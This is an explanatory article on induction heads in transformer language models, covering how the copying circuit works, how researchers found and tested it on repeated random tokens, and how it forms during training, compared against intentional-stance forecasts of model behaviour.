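# Induction heads and copying: what a circuit predicts about language model behavior

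## Two ways to forecast what a language model will write

A language model is a computer program that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which write by picking a likely next piece, adding it to the text and repeating the process. An automatic training process, rather than a programmer, determines how a model assigns these probabilities. It adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the model predicts a large body of text well. Since 2021 researchers have worked out what some small parts of these models do. One of the first parts they explained was the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of whatever followed it.

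Suppose someone gives a model this text:

*lamp seven crust Ohio violin under maple forty lamp seven crust*

The text starts with eight randomly drawn words, then repeats the first three. Most people would predict that the model will write "Ohio" next, and there are at least two ways to reach that prediction before running the model. One is to start from the parts inside the model and what each of them does. The other is to treat the model as if it wanted something and ask what it would write to get it. Both ways lead to "Ohio" here, but on other texts they sometimes lead to different words.

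### From text to probabilities

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. If z_t is the logit of token t, then

p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_u exp(z_u),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against all the others by about 2.7.

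Loss measures how badly a prediction went. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. If a model gives "Ohio" a probability of 0.9 and "Ohio" comes next, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01, it is 4.6. When tokens are drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, giving each token a probability of 1 in 50,000 yields a loss of 10.8, and no model can do better on average the first time through. If the same tokens then repeat in the same order and the loss drops, the model must be copying, which is why researchers like to use random strings.

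Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most work on circuits relies on the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token first becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers. That vector starts off the residual stream, a running vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, while some of the models that researchers analyze have two. After the last layer, the stream at each position is the sum of the original vector and everything the layers added, and a final step converts it into logits. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can ask how much one component raised the logit of "Ohio", leaving aside a rescaling step that complicates the sum a little.

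Most layers contain feed-forward blocks, which work on each position separately, and attention heads. Only attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. At position i, a head determines where to read from by assigning a weight A_ij to every position j up to and including i, with the weights summing to one. It then takes the weighted sum Σ_j A_ij x_j of the residual stream vectors x_j, transforms it using a separate set of learned numbers that determine what information is carried over, and adds the result to the stream at i. A model without attention heads could use only the current token. It could learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but after "crust" it would predict whatever usually follows "crust", regardless of the earlier text.

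To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it, meaning they switch it off and measure how the model's behavior changes. The crudest method is to set the component's output to zero, but later layers then receive inputs unlike any they normally get, and those unusual inputs may cause the damage. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) instead replaced each head's output with its average over many prompts (the texts people give the model).

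### Two meanings of in-context learning

In-context learning is any improvement a model gains from the text in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers have measured it in two ways, and some of their disagreements come from conflating the two.

The first measure is the fall in loss along a text. The philosopher Levinstein illustrates it with a story in which Dave goes to see a Dr. Hilty. Nobody could guess the name at its first appearance, but when "Dr." appears again a sentence later, "Hilty" is easy to predict. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) measured this fall by subtracting the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th, then averaging over many texts. The more negative the result, the more the text in between has helped. They admit that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but report that other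 choices lead to the same conclusions.

The second measure is success at a task that the prompt teaches by example. For instance, a prompt might list a few English words with their French translations, then give one more English word for the model to translate. Yin and Steinhardt used prompts with ten worked examples and a question whose answer appeared nowhere in the prompt. Literal copying can't produce such an answer, so a copying circuit supports a direct forecast for the first measure but no obvious forecast for the second.

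The experiments support this fairly well. Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They removed induction heads and, separately, function vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task that the examples illustrate. Accuracy on the taught tasks depended mostly on the function vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the strongest function vector heads did about as little harm as removing heads at random. But in models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads for the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, although the gap narrowed as the models grew. Whether induction heads "explain in-context learning" therefore depends on whether the phrase refers to accuracy on taught tasks or to this drop in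 loss.

### Three stances

The vocabulary for comparing the two ways of forecasting is older than language models. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) considered how a person playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. One option is the physical stance, which means working out the machine's physical state and applying the laws of nature. This would work in principle but is impractically laborious, so people mostly use it for breakdowns, as when they predict that a flooded computer won't start.

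A forecaster who takes the design stance divides a thing into functional parts, assumes that each part does its task, and works out what follows, without considering what the thing is made of. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell from the dial when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The forecast fails if the clock is faulty, and predicting what a clock filled with liquid helium will do requires physics.

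A forecaster who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expects it to do whatever best serves those desires. A chess player facing a computer, for example, works out the best move and assumes the computer will make it. This is riskier than forecasting from the design stance, because it assumes that the machine's design is good as well as that the machine works as designed. A chess program with a flawed design can make a poor move while working exactly as designed.

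A forecast from a circuit is a design-stance forecast: it assigns a task to each part and assumes that the parts perform their tasks. Here, one head records which token came just before each position, and a second uses those records to find what followed the earlier "crust" and raise its logit, so the forecast is "Ohio". The forecast doesn't depend on what the words mean, and Olsson and colleagues stress that the rule holds whatever the tokens are. The design stance can apply even though training produced these heads and no engineer planned them, since Dennett applies it to kidneys and hearts as readily as to clocks.

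Design-stance forecasts also come at different levels of detail. Someone with all of a model's parameters could get the right probabilities every time by doing its arithmetic step by step, but that is running the model slowly. The circuit leaves out nearly all of that arithmetic, which makes it useful but also fallible. Levinstein points out that another head or a feed-forward block could push the logit of the copied token back down.

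Nobody has a complete list of a large model's parts to reason from. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes work toward a predictive theory of a model's internal algorithms, but it also describes fine-grained analysis of the largest models as expensive and sometimes intractable. Dennett turned to the intentional stance because he thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance.

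### The speaker's goal and the predictor's goal

Dennett gives a procedure for intentional forecasts. The forecaster treats the thing as a rational agent and works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a rule of thumb, it ought to believe the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. The forecaster then predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. The prediction need not be a single act. In a typical chess position, many moves are legal but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, so a forecast that narrows the options to those six still rules out most of the legal moves.

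Desires are harder to attribute to a language model than to a person. Dennett's list of people's desires starts with survival, the absence of pain, food and comfort. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often allows a fair guess at the third. An observer can usually assume that animals want to feed, flee, fight or mate, and can infer their beliefs from what they do. With a language model, the observer is unsure of both the beliefs and the desires. Reducing the training loss is one obvious candidate for a desire, but Smith and colleagues doubt that it would be a psychological goal, just as animals don't think about spreading their genes.

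So an intentional forecast about a language model is of little use until the forecaster says which goal it assumes. Two goals are plausible enough to use. The speaker's goal is one that suits the model as a participant in a conversation, such as answering correctly or following an instruction. The predictor's goal is to give each possible next token the probability that the text so far warrants. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, similarly distinguishes a chatbot from the bare model inside it, for which every prompt amounts to the same question about which words are likely to come next. He doubts that either has beliefs in the full sense, but a forecaster can assume a goal without settling that question.

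On many prompts, both goals lead to the same forecast. After "The first person to walk on the Moon was", the name Neil Armstrong is both the correct answer and the likely continuation. The forecasts differ for a prompt in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022): "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." Under the speaker's goal, the forecast is a short, simple account of the landing. Under the predictor's goal, the forecast depends on what kind of document contains that sentence with nothing before it. Quite possibly it is a list of exercises, in which case the next line is another exercise.

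GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of internet text, produced such a list, with requests to explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old, then relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on people's demonstrations and rankings of answers, produced an answer about people going to the moon and taking pictures of what they saw. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment research, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern", as though the prompt were text on a random web page. His explanation is also intentional, but it attributes a predictor's goal to the model instead of a speaker's.

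The example clearly shows how the two goals differ, but it is much weaker evidence about which forecasts better. OpenAI chose it to advertise the newer model, and Leike explained the output after seeing it. The predictor's goal would also have fitted other outputs almost as well, because many web pages follow a request like that with an answer.

### What makes a forecast informative

A forecast is informative if someone made it before the result was known, if it could have been wrong, and if a rival forecast differed from it. Dennett illustrates the first condition with a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would keep still, as the lectern does. But everyone already knew the lectern would keep still and chose the belief and desire to fit, so attributing them to it adds no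 predictive power. Astrology often fails the second condition because its prophecies are vague enough to fit almost any event.

The third condition is the easiest to overlook. Dennett imagines a Martian who can compute the path of every particle on Earth and who competes at prediction with an ordinary human. Both overhear one side of a phone call, and the human gathers from it that someone will be home within the hour with the boss and a bottle of wine. Both predict that a car will pull up and two people will get out. Because they predict the same thing, the car's arrival can't show whose method was better. The human needed far less information, which Dennett thinks counts for a great deal, but that is a different advantage from being right where the other was wrong.

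The circuit and the predictor's goal give the same forecast for the random string. Three tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 have a one in 125 trillion chance of matching "lamp seven crust", so the text is almost certainly repeating itself, and a good predictor should put nearly all its probability on "Ohio". The speaker's goal gives hardly any forecast, because a helpful agent given a string of unconnected words might continue it or might ask what the user wanted. If a model writes "Ohio", that result therefore doesn't favor the circuit over the predictor's goal, or the reverse. Comparing the two requires a question on which their forecasts differ, such as how many layers a model needs before it can copy, or what it writes when the earlier passage is a poor guide to what comes next.

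## Random tokens repeated in a two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward blocks. They left these blocks out because they had made little progress in understanding them, and they called the omission a major weakness of the work. Without these blocks, the model's logits are, apart from rescaling, a sum of one contribution from the current token and one from each head. Their models typically had 12 heads per layer, a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a context of 2,048 tokens.

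### What a single attention layer can do

To set its attention weights, a head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position it can read. The dot product of the query with a key is an attention score, and the formula that turns logits into probabilities also turns these scores into the weights. If x_i is the residual stream at the current position and x_j the stream at an earlier one, the score is

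s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j,

where the matrix W_QK combines the weights for queries and keys. Elhage and colleagues call this the query-key circuit, or QK circuit. The output-value circuit, or OV circuit, multiplies the stream at each attended position by another matrix, W_OV, and so determines how attending there changes the logits. Researchers can study the two separately. If they run a model once, save its attention weights and run it again with those weights fixed, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

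In a one-layer model, each stream holds only the vector of its own token when the heads read it. Apart from the effects of position, both circuits are then tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, or about 2.5 billion entries each. The QK table contains a score for every pair of current token and earlier token. The OV table shows how attending to each token changes the logit of every possible next token. A head can use these tables to raise the logit of "mind" when the current token is "in" and "keep" appeared earlier. But attending to "keep" raises the same next tokens whatever the current token is, so a head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind.

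One-layer models do copy. In one of them, 10 of the 12 heads mainly raised the logit of the token they attended to. Their QK tables restricted this copying to tokens that, judging by the training text, could plausibly follow the current one. The way words split into tokens sometimes lets one layer imitate an induction head. For example, the name "Ralph" is a single token after a space but otherwise splits into "R" and "alph", so a head at "R" can attend to an earlier "Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

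None of this is enough to continue *lamp seven crust Ohio violin under maple forty lamp seven crust*. When the current token is "crust", the score that a first-layer head gives to "Ohio" can depend on those two words and their positions. It can't depend on which word came just before "Ohio", because the stream at that position doesn't contain this information yet. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) also explain that the task needs two layers because "Ohio" and the second "crust" initially share no information. A one-layer model could raise the logits of all the words in the text equally, but with 50 different words, the right one would have a probability of about 1 in 50, for a loss of 3.9 nats. It could also copy from a fixed distance back, but this works only if the repeat has that length. The limit applies to standard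 attention layers, and Olsson and colleagues later changed one-layer models so that they could copy.

### How the researchers found the circuit

A second-layer head reads streams to which the first layer has already added something. What the first layer added can affect the second-layer head's queries, its keys or the information it carries over, and Elhage and colleagues call these effects Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. To find out which heads worked together, they multiplied the matrix with which a first-layer head writes by the matrix with which a second-layer head reads, and measured the size of the product. For K-composition the measure was

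‖W_QK(second head) W_OV(first head)‖ / (‖W_QK(second head)‖ × ‖W_OV(first head)‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. They then subtracted the value that random matrices of the same shape would give.

In the figure Elhage and colleagues published, the only links that stood out ran from a single first-layer head, which attended mostly to the previous token, to the keys of several second-layer heads. They then found that, in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, these second-layer heads often attended to an earlier instance of the token that came next, for example within the names "Dursley" and "Potters". When the current token hadn't appeared before, the heads attended to a special token at the start of the text and did nothing.

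The original figure was partly wrong. After publication, the researchers found that their software had reordered a product of matrices to save time. This leaves the eigenvalues unchanged but can change the norm, so they had plotted a different quantity from the one they intended. The corrected figure still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but it also shows that two of the induction heads draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Even in this small model, the circuit was therefore more complex than its simplest form, which pairs one previous-token head with one induction head.

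### The test on random tokens

A single paragraph of a famous novel couldn't show whether the heads followed a general rule or relied on how names and phrases recur in English. Elhage and colleagues had guessed that the heads attend to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token. If so, they reasoned, the heads should also do this on "totally random repeated patterns". They called this probably the hardest possible test of the heads, because knowing which tokens usually follow which wouldn't help.

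The researchers drew tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary, showed the model the same sequence three times in a row and plotted where the heads attended. The induction heads attended as the rule required, which the researchers considered "pretty strong evidence" for the rule. The prediction could easily have failed. If the heads had relied on which tokens usually follow each other in English, their attention should have scattered, because the training text would have contained hardly any of the token pairs in the random sequence.

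Elhage and colleagues didn't report losses or probabilities for the random sequences. Their plot shows where the heads attend, which is the first part of the prediction. The second part, that the heads then raise the logit of the token they attend to, rests on their analysis of the OV circuits.

### From the second "crust" to "Ohio"

The circuit starts working well before the text begins to repeat. In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies the identity of the token there. The stream at position 4 then contains both the current token, "Ohio", and the previous token, "crust". They don't overwrite each other, because the stream has hundreds of dimensions and a head can write to a part of it that the token's own vector hardly uses.

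At position 11, where "crust" appears for the second time, the induction head computes a query from the current token. Its keys come from the previous-token head's output, so each position's key represents the token before it.

| Position | Token | Token copied from the previous position | Match with "crust" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | seven | lamp | no |
| 3 | crust | seven | no |
| 4 | Ohio | crust | yes |
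| 5 | violin | Ohio | no |
| 11 | crust | seven | no |

The head therefore attends to position 4, where the token is "Ohio". Its OV circuit reads that token and raises the logit of "Ohio" at position 11.

Elhage and colleagues write the part of the QK circuit responsible for this as

Id ⊗ A^{h−1} ⊗ W,

where h−1 is a label for the previous-token head and not an exponent. The first factor concerns the query. It is the identity, Id, because the query uses the current token and nothing from any other position. The second factor, A^{h−1}, is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, and it indicates that each key uses information from one position back. W is a table with a match score for every pair of tokens. For a current position i and an earlier position j, the term contributes

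s_ij = Σ_k A^{h−1}_jk W(t_i, t_k),

where t_i is the token at position i. If the previous-token head puts all its attention on the position just before j, everything in the sum disappears except

s_ij = W(t_i, t_{j−1}).

When W has large entries for a token paired with itself and small ones elsewhere, this score is high wherever the token before position j matches the current token. The token at position j doesn't appear in the formula, so it affects what the head copies but not where the head attends. The rule can therefore work for any pair of tokens.

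### How strong the effect has to be

The wiring determines which logit goes up, but the size of the effect depends on the numbers. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the induction head can attend to 50 positions, and the match score is 8 at the right one and 0 at the other 49. The right position then gets an attention weight of

e^8 / (e^8 + 49) = 2,981 / 3,030 ≈ 0.98.

Suppose also that without the head all 50,000 tokens would have the same logit, so that the loss would be 10.8 nats, and that the head's output raises the logit of "Ohio" by 15. The probability of "Ohio" becomes

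e^15 / (e^15 + 49,999) ≈ 0.98,

and the loss falls to about 0.02.

With a match score of 4 instead of 8, the attention weight would be 0.53 and the logit gain would shrink in proportion, to about 8. "Ohio" would then have a probability of only about 6%, and the loss would be about 2.9. In a longer text that filled all 2,048 positions, even a match score of 8 against zeros everywhere else would give an attention weight of only 0.59. So a model can contain a working induction circuit and still be poor at repeating random text. Predicting that it will write "Ohio" assumes that training has made the effect strong enough.

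### Reading matching and copying from the weights

The circuit needs W to give a high score to a token paired with itself, and the OV table to make a token raise its own logit. Elhage and colleagues tested for both using eigenvalues. If Mv = λv for a matrix M and a nonzero vector v, then v is an eigenvector of M and λ is its eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue of an OV table means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. For W, it means that some combination of tokens matches itself.

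Each diagonal entry in these tables gives a token's match with itself or its effect on its own logit. A matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so mostly positive eigenvalues mean that tokens match or copy themselves on average. In a random matrix, positive and negative eigenvalues are about equally common and many are complex, so a large surplus of positive ones is unlikely to arise by chance. All the induction heads in the two-layer model had strongly positive eigenvalues in both tables.

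The eigenvalue test can mislead about individual tokens. In an invented vocabulary of two tokens, a and b, suppose attending to a changes the logits of a and b by −1 and +2, and attending to b changes them by −3 and +4. The table of these changes has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to a lowers a's own logit. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that such cases are possible and treated the eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not proof. They found that the eigenvalues agreed with what they saw when they inspected the tables.

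In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported finding the same circuit in other two-layer attention-only models. To measure how well the simple description of each head accounts for its effect, his team replaced the head's attention with an idealized version and compared the resulting change in loss with the change from ablating the head. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a rule that attended to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%. Letting the rule match the last two tokens as well recovered another 10%. The simple description of the previous-token head is therefore almost complete, but even the extended rule for the induction head leaves about a quarter of its attention's contribution unexplained.

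Limited capacity may be part of the reason. A head in these models typically works in 64 dimensions but would have to distinguish 50,000 tokens for the rule to work on all of them. The online post *How do induction heads actually work in transformers* considers two detailed hypotheses about how a model might compress the information. Quick tests on a two-layer transformer suggested that the ideal mechanism was incomplete, and neither hypothesis explained the model's behavior well.

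### The same copying from a different circuit

In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different circuit with the same result. It works by what they call pointer arithmetic. At the second "crust", a head in an earlier layer attends to the first "crust", at position 3, and copies a vector that represents that position. The induction head uses this vector in its query, which is an example of Q-composition. It shifts the position forward by one, so it attends to position 4 and raises the probability of "Ohio".

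This is possible in GPT-2 because the model adds a vector for each position to the residual stream, where heads can copy it. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied add position information only while computing queries and keys. Success on a repeated random sequence can't distinguish between the two circuits, but ablating the previous-token heads could, because it should stop the copying in only one of them.

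A model can have positions in its stream without using them this way. Muşat and colleagues put position vectors in the stream of a two-layer model with one head per layer and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. They trained it to read a list of labeled items and then give the label of one of them. Because the model was small, they could display its weights as tables that covered every possible input. Apart from some noise, the tables showed the previous-token circuit: the first layer attended to the previous position, the second matched the current token against what the first had retrieved, and the model output the token that the second layer retrieved. Ordinary training can therefore produce the circuit in nearly pure form, although this training task required only that kind of lookup.

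### When the test becomes the definition

Weights are much harder to analyze in large models with feed-forward blocks, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behavior on repeated random sequences. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which they call prefix matching, and its output must raise the attended token's logit. They chose random tokens because, on ordinary text, heads that merely attend to plausible next words can look like induction heads.

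The prefix-matching score measures the first of these properties. If a text shows n random tokens and then shows them again in the same order, the score of head h is

PM(h) = (1/n) Σ_{i=n+1}^{2n} A^h_{i, i−n+1}.

For a position i in the second copy, the same token appeared at position i−n, so position i−n+1 contains the token that followed it. A head that always put all its attention on that position would have a prefix-matching score of 1. With 25 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens would score about 0.03. Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, and showed the model this sequence four times after a start token. They averaged the score over ten such texts. A high score alone doesn't show that a head copies, since in larger models they found a few heads that scored well but lowered the logit of the token they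 attended to.

The definition makes some later forecasts partly circular. If a researcher selects a head because it copies repeated random tokens, then correctly forecasts that it will copy others, this shows little more than that the score is reliable. The circularity is weaker for forecasts about a whole model's output, because other parts of the model could cancel the head's contribution. Still, forecasting that a model will continue a random string because it has induction heads is much less impressive under the 2022 definition than it was in 2021.

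*Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by a researcher who had spent six months on interpretability at Redwood Research, warns against mixing the two definitions. The first describes a mechanism in two-layer attention-only models, and the second describes behavior. The post says many people wrongly believe that researchers have also worked out the mechanism in larger models. It also reports that some heads in GPT-2 small depend heavily on context but score low on the defining test, and it is unclear what they do.

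The behavioral definition also doesn't specify what a head does when the current token has had several different successors. The test sequences rarely include this case, because a token normally has the same successor in every copy. Saanum (2025) examined induction heads in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that some favored the most recent successor and others the first. For some heads, the behavior also depended on the tokens before the current one. Two heads can therefore both pass the test but give different predictions on ordinary text, where most words have had more than one successor.

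The 2021 test is mostly free of this circularity. Elhage and colleagues had picked out the heads by their weights and by their attention on the Harry Potter paragraph, so the heads' behavior on random tokens was new information. The claim that one standard attention layer can't run the circuit isn't circular either, because it follows from how attention works rather than from measurements of heads. The eigenvalues are also independent of the test, since computing them doesn't require running the model on random sequences. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that the prefix-matching score correlated well with an eigenvalue measure of matching, so in those models the behavioral definition picks out heads with the right mechanism. They had no such check for large models.

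Elhage and colleagues themselves raised a different worry about circularity, because they had selected the heads for strong K-composition and then used the K-composition term as evidence about how the heads work. They answered that a strong link could just as well have had negative eigenvalues, and that the selection did not favor positive eigenvalues in the OV circuits. The software bug complicates this answer, because the quantity they actually computed responds especially strongly to the kind of link an induction head needs. But that quantity measures the link's size and not its sign, so a head that avoided matching tokens would have scored equally high. The positive eigenvalues are therefore still evidence for the circuit.

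The predictor's goal and the circuit both lead to the forecast that the two-layer model will continue the random string. Attributing the same goal to a one-layer model with the same training would lead to that forecast too, but the circuit implies that a standard one-layer model can't continue the string. The speaker's goal gives no forecast, because nobody had trained these models to hold a conversation.

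## The bump in the training loss

A model starts training with random weights and no induction circuit. Chris Olah noticed that the training loss of a two-layer model fell unusually fast for a short time early in training, then slowed again, which looks like a bump on a graph. Olsson and colleagues, a group at the AI company Anthropic that included Olah, proposed that induction heads form during the bump. To investigate, they studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. They explained the bump only after seeing it, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction. They made predictions later, when they altered the models and worked out from the circuit what should happen to the bump.

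### What changed during the bump

Twelve of the models had one to six layers, half with feed-forward blocks and half without. Olsson and colleagues trained each on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 snapshots during training. Six larger models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, with 14 or 15 snapshots each. The rest were controls and small models with different training text or a modified form of attention.

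The researchers used 10,000 texts to compute each snapshot's in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. A score of −0.4 means the 500th token is 0.4 nats easier to predict than the 50th, so the model typically gives it about one and a half times as much probability as it gives the 50th.

Early in training this gap was less than 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it grew to about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training. In the small models the change came earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. Before the change, the loss largely stopped improving after the 50th token of a text, so the model gained little from reading further. After the change, the loss kept falling past the 50th token.

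Prefix-matching scores rose in the same window, which means induction heads were forming. Olsson and colleagues call the whole event a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. But the one-layer models formed no induction heads, their loss curves had no bump, and their in-context learning scores stayed small.

The circuit also implies that previous-token heads form first, because an induction head of the usual kind can't match anything until a previous-token head has supplied the information it needs. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) reports this order in another small language model. Two first-layer heads began attending to the previous token between training steps 6,500 and 8,500. The prefix-matching scores of two second-layer heads rose only in the next stage, from step 8,500 to step 17,000, when the in-context learning score also improved.

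### How copying can move an average

The training loss is an average over all kinds of text, and copying can't help with most tokens. If the loss on a fraction f of tokens falls by d nats and nothing else changes, the average falls by f × d. Suppose a model learns arithmetic, and one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum. Even if the loss on each answer fell by 5 nats, the average would fall by only 0.00005 nats, far too little to see on a graph.

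Repetition is much more common than arithmetic. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) looked for pairs of consecutive tokens that had appeared earlier in the same text, leaving out pairs so frequent in the training data that a model could have memorized them. The second tokens of these repeated pairs made up 6.4% of the Pile, a large public collection of text. A transformer with 125 million parameters had an average loss of 0.77 nats on them and 2.52 on all other tokens.

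They also trained a model of about the same size that used long convolutions instead of attention. A long convolution weights earlier tokens by how far back they are, regardless of what they are, so it can't search for a match. That model's loss on the repeated pairs was 3.24, which is 2.47 nats higher than the attention model's. Because these pairs make up 6.4% of tokens, the difference adds about 0.16 nats to the average loss, which would be easy to see on a training curve. The two models differ in other ways, so this is only a rough guide to how much a transformer's loss would rise without induction heads.

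The share of repeated pairs depends on the text and on the cutoff for frequent pairs. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports about 273,000 repeated rare pairs in 16 million tokens, or 1.7%. For about one in six of these, the earlier occurrence was at least 512 tokens back, too far to affect the in-context learning score.

Copying affects the score as well as the average loss because the 500th token has ten times as much text before it as the 50th. Suppose, using invented numbers, that copying lowers the loss by 2.5 nats on 5% of tokens at position 50 and on 15% at position 500. The average loss then falls by 0.125 nats at position 50 and 0.375 nats at position 500, so the gap between them grows by 0.25 nats, close to the growth Olsson and colleagues measured.

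### Better at "The Dursleys", worse at "Mrs Potter"

Average loss doesn't show which predictions changed, so Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on each token of the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* at the start and end of the phase change. Most of the changes occurred where tokens repeated. The phrase "The Dursleys" appears several times and splits into four tokens, ending in "leys". During the phase change the model became much better at predicting "leys" because it could use an earlier instance of the phrase.

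The model also became worse at predicting some tokens. "Mrs Dursley" appears twice in the paragraph before the first "Mrs Potter". At the third "Mrs", an induction head attends to the tokens that followed the first two and raises the logit of "D", the first token of "Dursley". But the next word is "Potter", and the loss on it went up during the phase change.

The loss goes up because the probabilities must sum to one. Suppose the model without the head gives "D" a probability of 0.10 and "Potter" 0.05. If the head adds 3 to the logit of "D", its odds rise about twentyfold and its probability becomes 0.69. The probability of "Potter" falls to 0.017, although its logit hasn't changed, and the loss on "Potter" rises from 3.0 to 4.1 nats.

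These new errors are better evidence for copying than the gains. Almost any improvement in the model could have made "leys" easier to predict, but few would have made its predictions worse specifically where a word from earlier in the text is now followed by something new. Still, this evidence comes from one paragraph of text, and Olsson and colleagues call it anecdotal. They use it as an illustration and rely on their ablations for systematic evidence.

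### One-layer models and smeared keys

The induction circuit needs two attention layers, so a one-layer model shouldn't have a bump, and none of the researchers' one-layer models did. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) later supported this requirement with a proof that a one-layer transformer can perform the task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that can do so. Kaplan and colleagues had already noticed that one-layer transformers don't follow the smooth curves that relate loss to size in deeper models, and Olsson and colleagues think missing induction heads may be the reason.

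They consider this weak evidence on its own, however, because one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many other ways. So they looked for a change that would let a single layer do the copying. A standard layer fails because the key at each position contains no information about the token before it. The researchers let every head mix each key with the previous one, which they called smearing:

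k̃_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}.

Here k_j is the ordinary key at position j, k̃_j is the smeared key that replaces it, and α is a number the model learns for each head. The function σ turns α into a fraction between 0 and 1. The first position has no predecessor, so its key stays the same.

In *lamp seven crust Ohio … lamp seven crust*, a head with σ(α) close to 0 gives "Ohio" a key that represents "crust". At the second "crust", the head can match the current token to that key and attend to "Ohio". Smearing doesn't change the values, so the head still copies "Ohio" and not "crust". If σ(α) were 0.5, the first "crust" and "Ohio" would match equally well, and the head would split its attention between them. Smearing thus makes the circuit possible in one layer, but the circuit still has to form during training.

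Olsson and colleagues reasoned that if induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might do so earlier than usual. If they are only one of several major causes, some of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

The one-layer models with smeared keys did learn in context, and the two-layer ones did so earlier than standard two-layer models. Olsson and colleagues write that larger models also improved earlier, but the smeared-key models they present have only one or two layers. Even so, this is the best forecast in their work, because they predicted that a small change to one part of the model would produce a result that hadn't occurred in any standard one-layer model.

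A later experiment with a similar change suggests that smearing didn't simply make the models better at everything. In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) let each head mix neighboring values as well as neighboring keys. They trained models on random sequences. Within each sequence, a given token was always followed by the same token. Models with one standard layer had trouble learning the task. Models with two standard layers learned it perfectly, and so did models with one modified layer, which learned much faster. Using four standard layers instead of two didn't speed up learning.

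Xu and colleagues also tested a task that copying from the text can't solve. The models had to memorize about 200 fixed triples of tokens during training and produce the third token after seeing the first two. The modified models did no better than standard ones, so the change helped with copying but not with memorization, as one would expect from the circuit. The researchers then trained models with 2.9 billion and 19 billion parameters and reported benefits for language modeling, though it is harder to tell what causes an improvement on ordinary text.

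### Removing the heads

Olsson and colleagues ablated attention heads one at a time across the training of the small models, performing more than 50,000 ablations in total. For each ablation, they ran the model once and saved all its attention patterns. They then ran it again with the head's output set to zero and the saved patterns in place. Later heads attended to the same positions as before, but the information they moved from those positions no longer included the ablated head's output.

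In the small attention-only models, induction heads produced almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Ablating most other heads increased the measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues explain that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge or from the earlier text. If an ablation damages the model's use of general knowledge, a larger share of its successful predictions comes from the earlier text, and the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens grows.

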